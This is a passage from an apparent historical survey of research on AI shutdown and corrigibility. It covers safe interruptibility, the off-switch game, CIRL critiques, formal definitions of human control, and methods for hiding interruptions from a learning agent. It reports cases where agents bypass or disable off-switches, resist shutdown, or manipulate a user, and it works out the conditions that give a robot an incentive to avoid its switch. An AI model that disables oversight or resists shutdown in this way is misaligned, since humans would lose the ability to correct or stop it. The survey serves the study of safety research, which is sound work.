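The proofs assume bounded rewards, suitably shrinking learning rates, and a finite number of states, each of which the agent can reach from every other. The agent must also try every action in every state infinitely often, which is difficult if interruptions become nearly certain. Under one schedule that works, the agent explores with probability c/√n on its nth visit to a state and escapes interruption with probability at least c′/√n, where c and c′ are constants between 0 and 1. If there are m actions, it freely tries any particular one with probability at least cc′/(mn). The sum of these probabilities over successive visits grows without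 limit, as 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … does, so the agent tries each action infinitely often.

The proof for Q-learning then takes one short paragraph, because it relies on convergence theorems from 1994 and 2000. The new part is mostly the definition of safe interruptibility. Orseau and Armstrong showed that a known property of off-policy algorithms solves a safety problem, so someone who used Q-learning for other reasons would have had the benefit without reading the paper.

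### A universal agent

Orseau and Armstrong also wanted a result for worlds in which an agent can make irreversible mistakes. They used an idealised agent by Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter that can learn any deterministic world a computer program could simulate. They chose it over Hutter's AIXI, the best-known agent of this general kind, because AIXI depends so heavily on its prior beliefs that it may never become optimal, even on average. The Lattimore-Hutter agent works through an ordered list of possible worlds, discards those that its observations contradict, and follows the best plan for the first one left. From time to time it also explores with a burst of random actions.

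They made the bursts more frequent, with a probability on the order of 1/√t at step t instead of 1/t, and proved that the agent is then safely interruptible in the weak sense. The true world always stays on the list, so the agent eventually settles on one entry. If the plan for that entry kept falling well short of the best plan for the true world, a long enough run of the right random actions would produce an observation that contradicts the entry. Interruptions spoil many of these runs, but there are so many bursts that one is certain to succeed eventually, and the agent would then discard the entry it had settled on. The bursts are still rare enough not to affect the long-run average.

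The theorem sets θₜ at 1 − 1/log(t + 1). With natural logarithms, the agent complies with about 93% of interruptions after a million steps, and with 99% only after some 10⁴³ steps. No computer can carry out the agent's calculations, so nobody could build it. Orseau and Armstrong present it as a theoretical counterexample to the concern, which they trace to Omohundro and Bostrom, that a superintelligent agent may resist shutdown.

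### How far the result reaches

The counterexample is narrower than it sounds. In *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky (2017) called the paper "groundbreaking" but objected that it changes only what happens after an interruption. An AI that foresaw its first interruption, and realised it had to keep running to reach its goal, would still have a reason to prevent it. The objection fairly describes what Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa leave out, since neither plans ahead. It is less clearly right about the universal agent, which does plan. Like Armstrong's 2010 agent, which planned as if the explosives would never go off, the universal agent plans as if it will always be in control, because its models predict what it will observe from its actions but never predict that something will override them.

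Yudkowsky's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a sufficiently advanced AI that knew about the interruption code would have no reason to keep it. Orseau and Armstrong's agents cannot remove the code, because in the model an agent's actions cannot affect its own program. The 2010 agent had a similar weakness.

The paper also assumes that the designers have given the agent the correct reward function, whereas Soares and colleagues wanted corrigibility mainly for cases where the reward function is wrong. MIRI's *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) accordingly describes interruptibility as an attempt to formalise "one piece" of corrigibility.

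Orseau and Armstrong did not know whether every algorithm could easily be made safely interruptible. They mention policy search, which adjusts the policy directly instead of deriving it from a table of values, as an uncertain case. This question has become more important because developers commonly train language models with policy-gradient methods, which are a form of policy search. Orseau and Armstrong also asked whether θ could approach 1 faster without losing the guarantees.

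Scheduled interruptions pose a different problem. If the warehouse closes for an hour every night at 2 a.m., the robot should finish delivering what it is carrying by then. But a safely interruptible robot acts as if it will never be interrupted, so it may well be halfway across the yard with a box when the warehouse closes. Orseau and Armstrong thought that this "may require a completely different solution".

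### The authors, the conference and the references

The paper gives Orseau's affiliation as Google DeepMind and Armstrong's as both FHI and MIRI. In the acknowledgements, Orseau and Armstrong thank people at all three institutions but name only Alexander Tamas, a donor. In *How Oxford and Google DeepMind are making artificial intelligence safer*, Pickles gives Armstrong's full title at Oxford as Alexander Tamas Fellow in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning.

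The Association for Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (AUAI) held its 2016 UAI conference in Jersey City in June. According to AUAI's *Submission Instructions* (2016), authors had until 1 March to submit up to nine pages and could respond to the first reviews in mid-April. Oxford's catalogue entry for *Safely interruptible agents* (2016) gives the acceptance date as 6 May and marks the paper "Peer reviewed", while FHI's final report lists it as "Reviewed (other)", which is less clear. The paper is one of 85 in the main proceedings, AUAI's *32nd Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence 2016* (2016), and begins on page 557. The conference was a clear step up from the 2015 workshop and brought the problem to researchers who had not come to hear about AI safety.

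Another paper in the volume also had a link to MIRI. Fallenstein, a co-author of "Corrigibility", wrote it with Jan Leike and Jessica Taylor, on a problem in game theory. Orseau had a second paper there too, written with Leike, Lattimore and Hutter, on a method of exploration called Thompson sampling. Publishing ordinary learning theory at the same meeting may have helped Orseau's safety paper find competent reviewers. AUAI's *Accepted Papers* (2016) lists only FHI as Armstrong's affiliation, so a count based on that list would miss the connection with MIRI.

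The reference list combines two literatures that previously had little to do with each other. Of its 20 entries, six are standard works on reinforcement learning, including Sutton and Barto's textbook and the convergence theorems. Six more concern universal agents, mostly by Hutter, Lattimore and Orseau. Four come from the literature on AI risk: Omohundro's 2008 paper, Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, "Corrigibility", and a paper by Armstrong. The other four include a survey of safe exploration and a joke-conference paper about a program that pauses Tetris for ever to avoid losing.

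The paper's references on AI risk all appear in the introduction, where they explain the motivation and cover earlier attempts. None of the proofs depend on them, so a reader from mainstream reinforcement learning could follow them all without having heard of MIRI. The theorems rely on the other two groups of references. Satinder Singh, the Michigan researcher whom Open Philanthropy later named among CHAI's collaborators, co-wrote four of the six standard works.

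The entry for Armstrong's own paper is slightly wrong. It lists "Utility indifference" as a 2015 workshop paper, but that is the title of the 2010 report. Armstrong's workshop paper was "Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents". With so few papers, such errors can distort citation counts.

In the institute's press release, Armstrong said there was "relatively little awareness of these problems in the wider machine learning community", which he attributed to the field being new. Orseau called the collaboration "one of the first steps toward AI Safety research".

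### The "big red button"

The paper got more press coverage than most conference papers. In its June newsletter, MIRI (2016) listed seven outlets that had covered it, including BBC News and Gizmodo, and called the coverage "often hyperbolic". Newsweek wrote that the methods "could one day save the world" from an AI apocalypse, and presented a "big red button" as Google's answer to machines that nobody can switch off. eWeek's *Google, Oxford Researchers Study Way to Stop AI Systems From Misbehaving* (2016) described "what amounts to a kill switch" and mentioned HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

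Orseau and Armstrong were partly responsible for the image of a "big red button", since the phrase is in their abstract. They assumed a button that can override the agent, at first only some of the time, and asked what the agent would learn from its use. Their paper contains no button design or experiments, and its results for practical algorithms concern two methods that were already in textbooks.

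Business Insider's article *Google has developed a 'big red button'* is more accurate than its headline. It reports the results for Q-learning and Sarsa, and quotes the admission that other algorithms may not be so easy to repair. The Press Herald, a Maine newspaper, described the warehouse example correctly through the part about the rain. It then said that an ideal kill switch would stop the robot from remembering the shutdown, like a "chloroform-soaked rag". This is close to deleting the interrupted episodes, which Orseau and Armstrong warn against in their first footnote.

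## 2016–2023: The off-switch game and its first critics

Safely interruptible agents leave the button alone because their learning algorithms take no account of interruptions. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a different reason for a robot to leave it alone: the person pressing it may know something the robot doesn't. They modelled this as a game in which the robot and the human each make one move, and proved that a robot unsure what the human wants does best to let her decide, provided she doesn't make too many mistakes.

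### A reward that only the human knows

The game belongs to a family of models called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL, which the same four researchers introduced at NeurIPS in 2016. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a program watches somebody act and infers which reward function would make those actions sensible. In CIRL, the human and the robot act in the same Markov decision process and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ. This parameter represents what the human wants, such as whether a robot vacuum cleaner's owner cares more about speed or quiet. The human knows θ, but the robot starts with a probability for each possible value and updates these probabilities as it watches the human act.

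According to Russell (2017), in *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI*, a robot that plays such a game optimally has an incentive to ask questions before it acts. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes a case in which every action that is best for the human's real goal is also best for some other goal. A robot that only watches her pursue her goal cannot become certain of it from such an action, even if she never makes a mistake. If she knows that the robot is learning, she could choose a more informative action. Recent papers usually call these models "assistance games".

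### One round

Suppose a household robot is about to throw out a stack of old papers. Throwing them out is worth U to the owner, and only she knows U. The robot moves first and has three options. It can bypass the off switch and act at once, which yields U. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can announce its plan and wait for the owner, who either lets it go ahead, yielding U, or switches it off, yielding 0.

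A rational owner lets the robot go ahead if U is positive and switches it off if U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth max(U, 0), the larger of U and 0. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0, so the same holds for the averages:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the robot's expected payoff from waiting, and the right side is its expected payoff from the better of acting and switching itself off. If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better.

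For example, suppose there is a 60% chance that the papers are rubbish, in which case throwing them out is worth 10, and a 40% chance that the owner needs them, in which case it is worth −10. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the owner stops the robot if she needs the papers. Waiting is worth 4 more than acting because she prevents an expected harm of 0.4 × 10 = 4.

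The inequality is a version of a standard result in decision theory, that free information never has negative expected value. The philosopher Sven Neth has since argued that an AI agent might not value information this way. The inequality also depends on the owner's choice carrying information about U. If lightning switched the robot off half the time, waiting would be worth only 1, and the robot would do better to disable the switch.

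The lightning case resembles the difficulty in the 2015 paper, where the agent wanted either to prevent a button press or to cause one. In the slides *The Off Switch*, Hadfield-Menell traces this difficulty to models that treat the human's decision as a fixed probability. In such a model, uncertainty about the reward makes no difference, because a robot that cannot learn more about the reward may as well act on the average reward. In the off-switch game, the robot does learn more, because a press is evidence that its plan was bad.

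### When the human makes mistakes

If the owner makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

Waiting and acting are both worth 2 when the owner's error rate, e, is 0.4. If the owner errs more often than that, the robot does better to bypass the switch. The more confident the robot is, the lower this threshold becomes. If it is certain that the papers are rubbish, acting is worth 10 and waiting is worth 10(1 − e), so it does better to bypass the switch if there is any chance that the owner will make a mistake.

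Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not always regard this as a flaw. A driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch, because it is clear what the car should do and the toddler is unlikely to judge a fault correctly.

They also study a more realistic human, who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. She lets the robot go ahead with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

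where a larger β means more random choices. In the example with the papers, β = 10 gives an error rate of about 27% and makes waiting worth 3.3. With β = 30 the error rate is about 42%, and waiting is worth 1.8, slightly less than acting. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C)

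Here π′(U) is how quickly the human becomes more willing to approve the plan as its value rises, and P(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term therefore grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the human's choice follows the plan's value. The second term is what the robot would lose if she intervened at random.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that receives a noisy signal of what a customer wants. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the true uncertainty. Making it more uncertain than that strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful to the customer. The loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from, because it also had to decide which one to propose.

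Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, dropped the assumptions about normal distributions and this particular pattern of mistakes. They represent a human who errs with probability e as a rational player who, with probability e, wants the opposite of what is good for her. This lets them use ordinary game theory. The robot's choice then depends on only five numbers: the probability that the plan is good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and the human's error rate in each case. (The printed theorem has the wrong probability in one term, but the proof has the right one.)

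Waiting in the example is worth 6 − 6e₊ − 4e₋, where e₊ is the owner's error rate on good plans and e₋ the error rate on bad ones. An owner who approves everything has e₊ = 0 and e₋ = 1, so waiting is worth 2, the same as acting. If an anxious owner stops every bad plan but also more than two thirds of the good ones, waiting is worth less than 2. So when the robot would otherwise act, only mistaken vetoes give it a reason to bypass the switch.

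Wängberg and Mikael Böörs were at Linköping University in Sweden, and their co-authors Elliot Catt, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter were at the Australian National University. According to its bibliographic record, the paper appeared at the AGI conference in Melbourne in August 2017, in a volume that Everitt co-edited. It counts as an extension by the definition used here, but it is not clearly independent, because it grew out of a workshop in MIRI's MIRIx programme. An Australian research grant partly funded the work.

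### From a colloquium to the main track

Hadfield-Menell presented the idea on 8 June 2016, while newspapers were still writing about Google's "big red button". He spoke at the *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI (CSRBAI)*, which MIRI and FHI held at MIRI's offices in Berkeley. His slides already contain early forms of the main theorems and use the 2015 paper's definition of corrigibility. Everitt spoke two days later. The programme also lists established professors from outside the safety groups, including Bart Selman of Cornell and Michael Wellman of Michigan.

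Hadfield-Menell and three colleagues posted "The Off-Switch Game" as a preprint later in 2016, which is why some papers cite it with that year. They presented it at the AI, Ethics, and Society workshop at AAAI-17 in San Francisco on 4 February 2017. Later that year it appeared in the main track of IJCAI, whereas "Corrigibility" had gone no further than a workshop. It is on pages 220 to 227 of the IJCAI proceedings, under agent theories, coordination and cooperative games.

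All four authors list Berkeley as their affiliation, and Pieter Abbeel also lists OpenAI and the International Computer Science Institute. The acknowledgements include both safety funders (CHAI, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute) and ordinary research funders (the US National Science Foundation and Berkeley Deep Drive, a university centre for research on self-driving cars).

Abbeel's co-authorship of the paper is evidence that a leading reinforcement-learning researcher knew of the problem and thought it worth publishing on, but weaker evidence that the field took it up. The host of the podcast AXRP, interviewing Hadfield-Menell in 2021, named Dragan, Abbeel and Russell as Hadfield-Menell's doctoral advisers, and advisers are commonly co-authors on their students' papers. Abbeel's OpenAI affiliation doesn't settle the matter, since OpenAI did much mainstream reinforcement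 learning but also gave safety as one of its purposes. A follow-up from Abbeel's other students, without Russell or CHAI, would be better evidence that the field took up the problem.

CIRL builds on inverse reinforcement learning, which owes much to Russell's work with Andrew Ng in 2000 and to a 2004 paper by Abbeel and Ng. The Berkeley group was thus applying methods from its own field to the shutdown problem, whereas MIRI had started from decision theory.

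### The price of obedience

In the off-switch game, the robot starts with a belief about what the human wants, but it is not clear where that belief comes from. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a robot that has to form this belief from the orders it receives. In each round, the human orders an action and the robot decides whether to carry it out. The reward is a weighted sum of features of the action, such as its speed or cost. The human knows the weights but sometimes gives the wrong order.

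They measure the robot's obedience as the probability that it follows an order, and the advantage of autonomy as the extra reward it earns compared with a robot that always obeys. If the human never errs, the best robot always obeys. If she errs, a robot with a correct model of her can do better by sometimes disobeying, and as it learns her preferences, it comes to follow only the orders that are best. A self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in the snow, but should not let a child switch to manual driving by accident.

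The result depends on the robot having the correct model of what the human cares about. Milli and colleagues simulated robots whose models were missing some of the relevant features. A shopping robot whose model includes prices and distances but not its owner's nut allergy might treat her order for expensive bread as a mistake. Such robots disobeyed too often, and some did worse than a robot that always followed orders. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than a blindly obedient one. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should prefer a model with too many features to one with too few.

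They also found that the theoretically best way for a robot to learn a human's preferences is not the safest. That method averages over all the preferences she might have, which makes it sensitive to a wrong estimate of how often she errs. A robot that instead picks the preferences under which her orders are most likely behaves the same whatever error rate it assumes. It also follows her first order if any preferences would make that order the best choice.

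This gives the designers a test. The robot obeys the first ten orders and treats each as if it were the only one. If it often cannot find preferences that would lead it to follow an order, its model is probably missing something, and it keeps obeying. In the simulations, robots whose models were missing features earned more with this test than without it, and robots with complete models lost nothing in the long run.

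Smitha Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell, all at Berkeley, wrote *Should Robots be Obedient?* without Abbeel. The paper appeared at IJCAI 2017, and the proceedings list it in a special track on AI and autonomy, not the main track.

### When the robot's model is wrong

Carey (2018), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, takes the problem of wrong models further. In Carey's example, a robot can do a safe job worth 1 or a risky job worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky job is worth either 2 or −50. The human knows θ and can give orders. But there is a 10% chance that a programmer typed a plus sign instead of the minus, so that the robot values the risky job at 2 + 52θ, which is 2 or 54. A robot with this fault prefers the risky job whatever it learns about θ, so it has no reason to follow the human's orders. The fault coincides with θ = 1 in 5%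 of cases, so the human loses 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 on average. Since she can never gain more than 2, the robot does her more harm than good.

An off switch doesn't help if the robot decides for itself whether to respond, because the faulty robot still values carrying on at 2 or more. If a separate mechanism forces it to stop, the human can order the safe job, switch off any robot that ignores her, and expect a value of 0.9. But if the robot can take a route on which the switch doesn't work, the faulty robot will take it to avoid the small chance that the human presses the switch by mistake.

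Carey then tries rewarding the robot for shutting down. If the designers give it 100 points, robots without the fault shut down as well, and the human gets nothing. If they give it exactly what it expects from continuing, small differences in points decide the outcome. The faulty robot accepts shutdown when avoiding the switch would lose it 0.01 points, and avoids the switch when doing so would gain it 0.01.

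Carey concludes that the theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button", because people need the button most when something else in the system has gone wrong. The test that Milli and colleagues proposed has the same weakness. If the robot's software confuses a good action with a bad one, the robot may seem to predict every order correctly and still do the wrong thing. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that works even if the rest of the program is faulty. Carey thinks it is feasible to describe such a system within CIRL.

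The theorem assumes that the robot's beliefs are correct, so the criticism does not refute it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had themselves listed wrong models as a subject for future work. They also pointed out that the human's choice is the robot's only source of information in the game. If the household robot could read the papers, it might disable the switch, read them and then decide. Later models relax other assumptions by showing each player only part of the situation or by letting players send signals.

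The conference paper appeared at AIES 2018, the first meeting of that conference, and lists Carey's affiliation as Ought, a nonprofit that worked on AI alignment. But Carey acknowledges support from MIRI in the preprint, Carey (2017), and MIRI introduced Carey as an assistant research fellow when it announced the paper.

When the game is repeated, the robot can refuse to shut down even if its model is correct. The LessWrong post *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* describes a 100-round game in which one action is worth −1 and another is worth 1. The robot proposes the bad action in the first round, and the human tells it to shut down. It correctly infers that the action is bad, but stays on because it could still earn up to 99 points from the other one. Giving the human a third answer, "wait", fixes this, because "shut down" then means that none of the robot's options is any good. The post also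 points out that people make more mistakes when they judge long plans, and that a robot that asks before picking up every mug would be useless.

In the comments on the post, someone who had advised on it wrote that, as far as they knew, the CIRL researchers never believed they had solved the cases Carey describes. The commenter also mentions a problem that Yudkowsky and others call "fully updated deference". Once the robot has learned all it can about the human's preferences, it has no uncertainty left to make it defer. If it has wrongly concluded that the human loves vanilla ice cream, her asking for chocolate will not change that conclusion.

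### Defining human control

By 2023 the proposals used such different models that it was hard to compare them. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, put them into one framework based on causal diagrams. The agent makes a decision, the human then either asks it to shut down or does not, the agent makes a second decision, and it either shuts down or carries on. Shutdown includes any other agents it has built. They call an agent "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

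- it is obedient, meaning that it always shuts down when the human asks;
- it keeps the human vigilant, meaning that she asks whenever, given what she can see, she would be better off if it shut down;
- it is cautious, meaning that shutting it down would not leave her worse off than a neutral level of 0.

Such an agent provably benefits the human. Whenever carrying on looks worse than shutdown, the vigilant human asks for shutdown and the obedient agent complies. On average, she therefore does at least as well as if the agent always shut down, and caution ensures that always shutting down would give her at least 0 on average. Without caution, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable, for example by taking over a power grid that fails without it.

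Carey and Everitt distinguish this from "shutdown alignment", in which the agent shuts down whenever it should, whether or not it follows instructions. In their example, a chatbot manipulates a user into asking for the opposite of what she wants, then does the opposite of what she asks. It is shutdown aligned because it shuts down at the right times. But if the user comes to care only about being obeyed, the chatbot still defies her, and her utility is −1, whereas shutdown would have given her 0. They proved that an agent is obedient and keeps the human vigilant if and only if, under every change in her wishes that leaves her equally vigilant, she does at least as well with the agent as with shutdown.

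| Design | What it can achieve | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | The agent obeys the requests it actually receives | Indifference must happen to keep the human vigilant and leave the agent able to shut down |
| Causal indifference | Full shutdown instructability | Indifference must happen to keep the human vigilant and the agent cautious |
| CIRL | Shutdown alignment | The agent must know what the human wants and what she has seen, and she must not ask for shutdown needlessly |
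| Constrained optimisation | Full shutdown instructability | The designers must specify vigilance and caution correctly |

Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed causal indifference in 2016. Under this proposal, the agent plans for both receiving a shutdown request and not receiving one, as if it could not affect which happens. It therefore prepares for shutdown and avoids building machines that nobody can stop, but it does not necessarily keep the human well informed.

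Constrained optimisation, Carey and Everitt's own algorithm, pursues a task subject to the three conditions. It works by construction, but they acknowledge that vigilance and caution both depend on what is truly good for the human. If the designers could write that down, they would have much less need for a shutdown button. Carey and Everitt hope that approximations, such as penalties for irreversible actions or tools that detect lying, will be enough.

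When the paper appeared, Carey was in Oxford's statistics department and Everitt was at DeepMind. It is listed in the proceedings of UAI 2023 in Pittsburgh, the same conference that had published "Safely Interruptible Agents" seven years earlier. Nate Soares, first author of "Corrigibility", and Rohin Shah of DeepMind commented on drafts. *The Off-Switch Problem*, an undated lecture by Nalisnick at the University of Amsterdam, suggests interest from outside this circle. It covers the 2015 corrigibility paper, the off-switch game and Carey and Everitt's definitions. The lecture doesn't extend the research, but it introduces the problem to students who may never have read a safety forum.

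## 2017–2021: Who extended safe interruptibility

The 2016 theorems on safe interruptibility mainly concerned a single agent that stores its estimates in a table. Over the next five years, several groups studied safe interruptibility with many agents, with neural networks, or with other ways of overriding an action. Orseau's colleagues at DeepMind did some of this work. Specialists in distributed computing at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, produced the most thorough extension.

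### Learning from someone else's interruptions

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Each car earns reward for speed and loses a little if it gets too close to the car in front. Adam sits in the front car and Bob in the one behind, which cannot overtake. Adam often takes control to brake, which slows both cars, but he doesn't brake when Bob's car is close behind because he is afraid of a collision. Bob's car therefore learns to tailgate, and Adam is then afraid to brake even when there is snow on the road and he needs to slow down.

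Adam's brakes still work, and Bob has never interrupted his own car, but Bob's car has learned from the interruptions of Adam's. Giving each car an algorithm that is safely interruptible on its own would not help, because Bob's car treats Adam's braking as part of its environment.

The 2016 definition also has a more basic problem when several agents learn at once. It requires an agent's policy to approach the one that would be best without interruptions, but each agent's best policy depends on what the others do, and the others keep changing. They may never even reach a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent could do better by changing only its own. Most multi-agent algorithms would therefore fail the 2016 test even without interruptions.

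El Mhamdi and colleagues instead define safety by how the agents learn at each step, whatever they end up learning. A group of agents is "dynamically" safely interruptible if it meets two conditions, whenever people interrupt and whatever the agents do during an interruption:

1. The probability θₜ that an agent complies can rise to 1 while the agents still try every combination of actions in every state infinitely often.
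2. Given the agents' current estimates, the state and the action, the probability of each possible new estimate does not depend on θ:

P(Qₜ₊₁ = Q | Qₜ, sₜ, aₜ, θ) = P(Qₜ₊₁ = Q | Qₜ, sₜ, aₜ)

The definition does not guarantee that the agents will end up with good policies. Interruptions can still push them into some states more often than others, and if there are several equilibria, this may decide which one they reach. However, their estimates cannot settle into an equilibrium that would have been impossible without interruptions.

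The first condition makes learning slow. Under one schedule, each agent explores with probability c/log t at step t and escapes interruption with probability c′/log t, where c and c′ are constants. In the worst case, the agents can try a new combination of actions only when all of them explore and escape at the same moment. With two agents, natural logarithms and both constants equal to 1, this happens about once in 36,000 steps after the first million. El Mhamdi and colleagues expect that designers could use faster schedules in practice, because operators rarely try to interrupt everybody at every step. (Their other schedule uses the m-th root of the number of visits to a state, where m is the number of agents. The proof seems to need the 2m-th root, since the probabilities as printed have a finite sum.)

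### When the second condition holds

Whether a group meets the second condition depends on what each agent records. Joint-action learners record every agent's actions. Given the state and those actions, the next state and the rewards do not depend on whether an agent chose its action or an interruption imposed it. Joint-action learners are therefore dynamically safely interruptible with any "neutral" learning rule, one that uses neither θ nor anything that θ affects. Q-learning is neutral, as is Orseau and Armstrong's modified version of Sarsa, but ordinary Sarsa is not.

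Joint-action learning scales poorly. Ten agents with five actions each have almost ten million joint actions in every state. Many systems therefore use independent learners, which record only their own actions, but even Q-learning is not safely interruptible with such learners.

The proof uses a game in which two agents each play 0 or 1 and earn a point if they match. Suppose agent B currently prefers 1 but picks at random 20% of the time, so it plays 0 in 10% of rounds. If people interrupt B to make it play 1, and it complies with probability θ = 0.9, it plays 0 in only 1% of rounds. Agent A sees only its own choice and its reward. When A plays 0, its chance of earning a point falls from 10% to 1%. What A learns about playing 0 therefore depends on θ, which breaks the second condition.

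El Mhamdi and colleagues fix this by signalling to every agent, at the end of each step, whether an interruption has affected any of them. If so, all the agents "prune" that step, meaning they do not learn from it. Agent A then counts only the rounds in which B played freely, and playing 0 once again earns a point in 10% of them. Similarly, Bob's car would ignore the moments when Adam brakes by hand, so it would not learn that tailgating prevents this braking.

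In the EPFL model, the decision to interrupt a step comes before its outcome, and pruning deletes only that step. The remaining steps are therefore a fair sample of what each action leads to. Deleting interrupted episodes is similar, but it misleads an agent if it hides an action's bad outcomes.

The repair depends on the signal, which El Mhamdi and colleagues call realistic because the agents already receive a reward signal from their environment. That assumption is reasonable for a fleet of cars that learns on one company's server, but less so if Adam's and Bob's cars come from rival manufacturers. The proofs also cover only agents that store their estimates in tables. El Mhamdi and colleagues left neural networks to future work and warned that a network might learn too much from the states that interruptions push the agents into.

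### Adding an adversary

A year later, most of the same group published *Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Åslund, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2018), which considers what happens when somebody tampers with an agent's observations. It describes an agent that people can interrupt in state y but not in state z. The agent's best action in y is a, which takes it to z. Its best action in z is b, which earns 16 points and returns it to y, whereas taking a in z loses 30 points and leaves it in z. If an adversary makes z look like y, the agent keeps taking a in z, and nobody can interrupt it.

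An agent that sometimes acts at random would eventually try b and return to y, where people can stop it. This creates a trade-off, because the agent can escape only if it sometimes departs from the best policy. The 2016 theorems let exploration die out over time. Åslund and colleagues keep some of it for ever, but their agents still comply with interruptions more and more reliably, as in the 2016 theorems.

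An agent that always takes some random actions may do something dangerous, such as walk off a cliff. Åslund and colleagues therefore let the agent rank its actions by estimated value and gradually stop trying the lowest-ranked ones. If the designers know the largest number of unsafe actions in any state, and if unsafe actions bring low enough rewards, the agent eventually avoids them all. A second scheme requires the designers to know less but leaves a negligible chance of an unsafe action. They call an agent "virtuously safe" if it is resilient to adversaries, explores safely and is dynamically safely interruptible.

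The guarantee of safe exploration holds only until the adversary attacks. Afterwards the agent in z uses its ranking for y, which puts the disastrous action a first. The preprint is marked as work in progress. It is closely related to a master's thesis of the same title, which Åslund (2018) wrote for a degree in life sciences, supervised by Rachid Guerraoui.

### Is the Lausanne group mainstream?

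Interruptibility was close to El Mhamdi and Guerraoui's usual subject. Guerraoui's Distributed Computing Laboratory works on systems that must keep functioning when some of their parts fail or send false information. Computer scientists call such parts "Byzantine", and the 2017 paper applies the word to human operators. It says a safely interruptible system should learn properly even if its operator interrupts it in the worst possible way. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui also co-wrote a paper for the same conference on training a model when some of the machines are Byzantine, and a follow-up in 2018.

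Their stated motive, however, was controlling AI. The 2017 paper mentions artificial general intelligence in its first sentence and refers readers to the Future of Life Institute's list of principles for AI researchers. The 2018 preprint calls "uncontrollable artificial general intelligence" a long-term worry. In Brouet (2017), *How can humans keep the upper hand on artificial intelligence?*, Guerraoui says that AI "will always seek to avoid human intervention". That claim goes well beyond the paper, whose theorems show that some learning agents have no such tendency.

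Neither paper names a funder, and all the authors give EPFL as their only affiliation. The papers' stated purpose makes them safety-motivated by the definition used here, but the laboratory has no visible tie to a safety organisation. Its main field is distributed computing rather than reinforcement learning, so it is best described as an outside group that took up the problem independently. Its work is good evidence that interest in safe interruptibility spread beyond the institutions that started it, but weaker evidence that mainstream reinforcement-learning researchers took it up.

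The group presented the paper on 5 December 2017 at NIPS, since renamed NeurIPS, according to EcoCloud's *Dynamic safe interruptibility a breakthrough in AI* (2017). The venue suggests a wider audience, though some of the paper's readers were already interested in safety. When Garriga Alonso (2018) led a discussion of it at Cambridge's engineering department, the announcement described corrigibility as a possible approach to "the value alignment problem".

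### Hiding the interruption in a virtual world

In *Enter the Matrix*, Riedl and Harrison (2017) proposed that a robot should not notice being interrupted. Mark Riedl was at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and a later version of the paper lists Brent Harrison at the University of Kentucky. In their design, pressing the button connects the robot's program to a simulation of the room it was working in. The program continues its task there and keeps collecting reward while a person steers the real machine out of danger. Since the program never loses reward, it does not learn to prevent people from pressing the button.

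Ending the interruption is harder. If the program regained control of a machine that somebody had moved across the room, it would lose reward on the way back to its work. Riedl and Harrison therefore keep the program in the simulation while a copy that cannot learn drives the machine back. The original takes over when the machine reaches a state that gives the highest reward the program has ever received.

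They tried this with Q-learning on a small grid. The robot earned 10 points for each step in the cell where it did its work and lost 1 point for each step elsewhere. In each 1,000-step trial, a simulated person pressed the button about 50 times, each time moving the robot away from its work.

| Condition | Points per trial | Does the robot disable the button? |
|---|---|---|
| No interruptions | 9,967 | No |
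| Interruptions only after training | 5,655 | No |
| Interruptions during training | 9,945 | Yes |
| Simulation, with the gradual return | 9,967 | No |
| Simulation, with an immediate return | 9,758 | No |

In the third row, the robot gives up 22 points to disable the button, far fewer than it would lose to interruptions. Part of the score in the fourth row is imaginary, because the real robot spent 263 steps of the trial away from its work. The result in the last row is also fragile. When Riedl and Harrison moved the button by one cell and removed the penalty for being elsewhere, the robot with the immediate return disabled the button every time.

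They did not prove that their method always works, and it needs a simulation very close to reality. If the task were easier in the simulation, the robot might learn to get itself interrupted. The program must also be unable to inspect or change the code that switches it between reality and the simulation. Armstrong's 2010 design and the 2016 agents share this weakness.

Riedl and Harrison's method is, by the strict definition, an alternative to Orseau and Armstrong's rather than an extension, because it does not use their formalism. Riedl and Harrison mention no tie to a safety organisation and discuss practical machines such as healthcare and errand robots. They had read the 2016 paper but wrongly describe it as modifying Q-learning, when it modified Sarsa and left Q-learning unchanged.

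### The off-switch gridworld

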